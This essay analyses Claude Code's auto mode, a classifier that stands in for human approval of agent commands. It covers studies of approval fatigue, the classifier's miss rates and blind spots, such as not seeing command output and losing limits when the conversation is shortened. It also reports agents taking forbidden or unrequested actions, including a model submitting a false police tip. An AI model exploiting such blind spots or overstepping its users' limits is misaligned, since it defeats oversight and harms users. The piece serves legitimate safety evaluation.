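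The staff figures have a different problem, which is that the models and the product were improving during those months. Those improvements would raise success and reduce the need for help even if withdrawal did some harm. Claude also judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded. As with robots, fewer interventions can mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that its supervisor paid less attention. Measuring the effect of withdrawal would require switching approvals off in randomly chosen sessions while keeping the model the same.

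### How the automatic check works

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

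Auto mode is a safety filter that takes over the blocking from a person, like the Blocker that replaced a human in the Atari experiments. It handles each action roughly as follows:

1. If the user has written a rule that allows or forbids the action, the rule usually decides. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that lets any Python program run.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project without review.
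3. Most other actions, chiefly shell commands and network requests, go to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block, it looks again and reasons before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, auto mode resumes. The Minecraft agent that asked for advice after repeated failures used a similar counter, but Claude Code counts only blocked actions. An agent that has misunderstood a bug and keeps reading the wrong files, like the one that spent 29 turns on yamllint, would never trigger it. Neither would edits to the wrong file inside the project. The check takes over the human's job of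 stopping dangerous actions, but not of noticing that the work is going in the wrong direction.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't get a command approved by arguing for it, and the output because it may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine what a command refers to. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a search or made it up.

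In tests that Anthropic published with the preview, the two-step check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

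Auto mode may also reduce the corrections users give when the agent asks them questions. In the February data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without such questions unless the user's instructions call for them.

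### Which human input carries corrections

Users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate is weak evidence of this approval fatigue, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them too.

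The two rates also don't show which kind of review produces more corrections. At these rates, someone who sees 50 permission prompts and one plan would refuse an average of 1.5 commands and 0.39 plans. But rejecting a plan can change everything the agent does next, while refusing a command may stop only that command. The user can also say what to change in a plan before the agent has edited anything. People may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake.

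Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the view that people steer mainly through plans. For the study, a model listed the important decisions in each of about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Ending step-by-step approval therefore removes people from a part of the work where they already made few decisions. They can still review plans, interrupt and give new instructions.

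How much those corrections help seems to depend on the person. When sessions ran into trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing, 15% of those led by users rated as experts in the subject still ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4% for novices. The analysis compared sessions with similar kinds of work and task value. However, Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected it or it corrected them, so the rating may partly reflect how well the session went.

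Before the default changed, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, according to Anthropic, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with checks off. Auto mode added supervision for anyone who switched to it after working with checks off.

### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 people

To test how carefully people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The researchers also ran auto mode's check on the same commands.

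| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, only six more commands than the check alone.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level. This is better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because every planted command should have been refused. Some of the decline could come from differences between testers. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the planted command appeared, the later group would contain more careless reviewers. Randomly assigning when each tester would see the command, and counting everyone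 assigned to see it late, would rule this out.

Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, and that low starting rate of rejection matters more than the later decline. They had no code of their own at risk, and a developer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. The study therefore shows that people paid to click through prompts are poor reviewers, but it probably overstates how poorly an engaged owner would do. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocks everything would score 100%.

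Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, when users still had to opt in to auto mode. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

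Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level the company tested.

This comparison is weaker than the one with paid testers, because the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 24 manual sessions and 24 auto mode sessions contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if an attempt it blocked was enough to get a session flagged, since those sessions would add to the total without adding any harm. Readers could check for this if the total number of sessions of each kind, and the number flagged, were published.

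Users also chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. People who chose auto mode early may have been more skilled, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Either would make auto mode look safer than it is. But people may also have used auto mode for longer and more ambitious jobs, where more could go wrong, and this would make it look less safe than it is. Some manual sessions may also have had little manual review, because many users had told Claude Code to stop asking for approval.

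Grading by a model adds another uncertainty. The model had to decide from the session record whether the user had asked for an action, the same judgment the check most often got wrong in Anthropic's earlier tests. If the grader makes similar mistakes, it could overlook some of the harm that the check let through. Human graders could measure how often this happens by grading a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each had used.

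The change of default offers a better comparison, because some plans switched on 14 August while Enterprise plans stayed on the old setting for longer. Comparing how the rate of harm changed in the two groups would remove much of the effect of individual choice, if the analysis included everyone on the affected plans and not only those who kept the new setting.

### Limits that only the user knows

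*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on a much harder problem. It used 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with requests that deliberately left some limits unstated. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without mentioning that it should delete only the user's own files. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its check on the older Claude Sonnet 5, whereas in most experiments with language models the corrector is the stronger model.

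The check blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the unstated limits (46%) and 19 of the 52 permitted actions (37%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then resubmitted the same actions, adding a sentence to each request that stated the limits. The check approved only 2 of the 24 forbidden actions, compared with 16 when the researchers repeated the test without the sentence. (The change from 13 in the first test to 16 in the repeat shows how much its decisions vary.) Its rate of false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When Claude Code redid all the tasks with the limits stated, it proposed no forbidden actions, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

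Yang and colleagues also tested the coding agents Codex and Qwen Code. The three agents took 143 forbidden actions, 132 of which broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. No automatic check could have applied those rules reliably, but an attentive user could have, because they know which files are theirs. Without a human approver, this kind of task is done without that knowledge, although the user can supply most of it in advance with one sentence.

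The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always correct and complete, while real users will forget some limits. A stated limit can also disappear during a long session. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, but Claude Code shortens old parts of the conversation to save space. If the shortening removes the message in which the user wrote "don't push", the classifier can no longer apply that limit. Anthropic advises users to write a permanent rule when they need a guarantee.

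The agent also gets less information from a block than it can from a user's refusal. In most sessions, it receives only the rule that the action matched, such as a rule against sending data outside the organisation, and not what the user wanted instead.

### Whether supervising agents erodes the skill to supervise

The case for auto mode rests on the premise that people are inattentive and that the system should be designed around this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think agents help cause the inattention, and that developers should change this.

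The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. When a machine takes over routine work, the person who used to do it practises less and follows events less closely. They are then needed only for rare, difficult failures, which they are less prepared to handle. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents that produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Developers come to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

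They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use human approval to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, which make careful review even harder. Robots trained on the assumption that silence means approval have a similar problem, because they learn to treat mistakes the supervisor missed as correct behaviour.

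Auto mode's return to manual approval fits Bainbridge's description. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks a person to judge a possibly dangerous action, though that person may not have followed the work for the past hour.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that better explanations would not solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations in detail and a convincing one can increase misplaced trust.

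The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence of lasting damage. The paper reports no new experiment and draws instead on research into other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and early brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within single sessions, so it may reflect temporary boredom. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which is hard to explain by a simple decline in vigilance, although harder tasks could account for it. A direct test would measure how well the same developers find errors in code without help, before and after several months of working with an agent.

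Neither side argues that people should approve every step. Mitchell and colleagues propose automatic checks for matters that need no judgment, and reviews that group related actions. Unlike Anthropic, they want to use the attention this saves to keep people capable. They suggest regular practice without the agent, recording one's own opinion before seeing the agent's, and planting known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. Anthropic planted errors once, in a study of 1,053 testers, to compare people with a program. An employer could do so routinely to decide when a reviewer needs a break.

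### Errors after approvals stop

None of these studies measured how an agent's error rate changes over a task once nobody is approving its actions. The check's ability to catch planted commands held steady over long sessions, but that result doesn't measure how often the agent proposes bad commands.

Counting harmful sessions doesn't show whether errors compound either, because longer sessions would more often contain harm even if the risk per action stayed constant. To detect compounding, Anthropic would need to record errors by their position in the session, include the actions that the check blocked, and compare sessions randomly assigned to each mode. It would also need to count ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis, which no safety system flags.

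Any such count would miss some errors because nobody finds them for months. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an Anthropic exercise in which the model invented and carried out tasks on random web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police.
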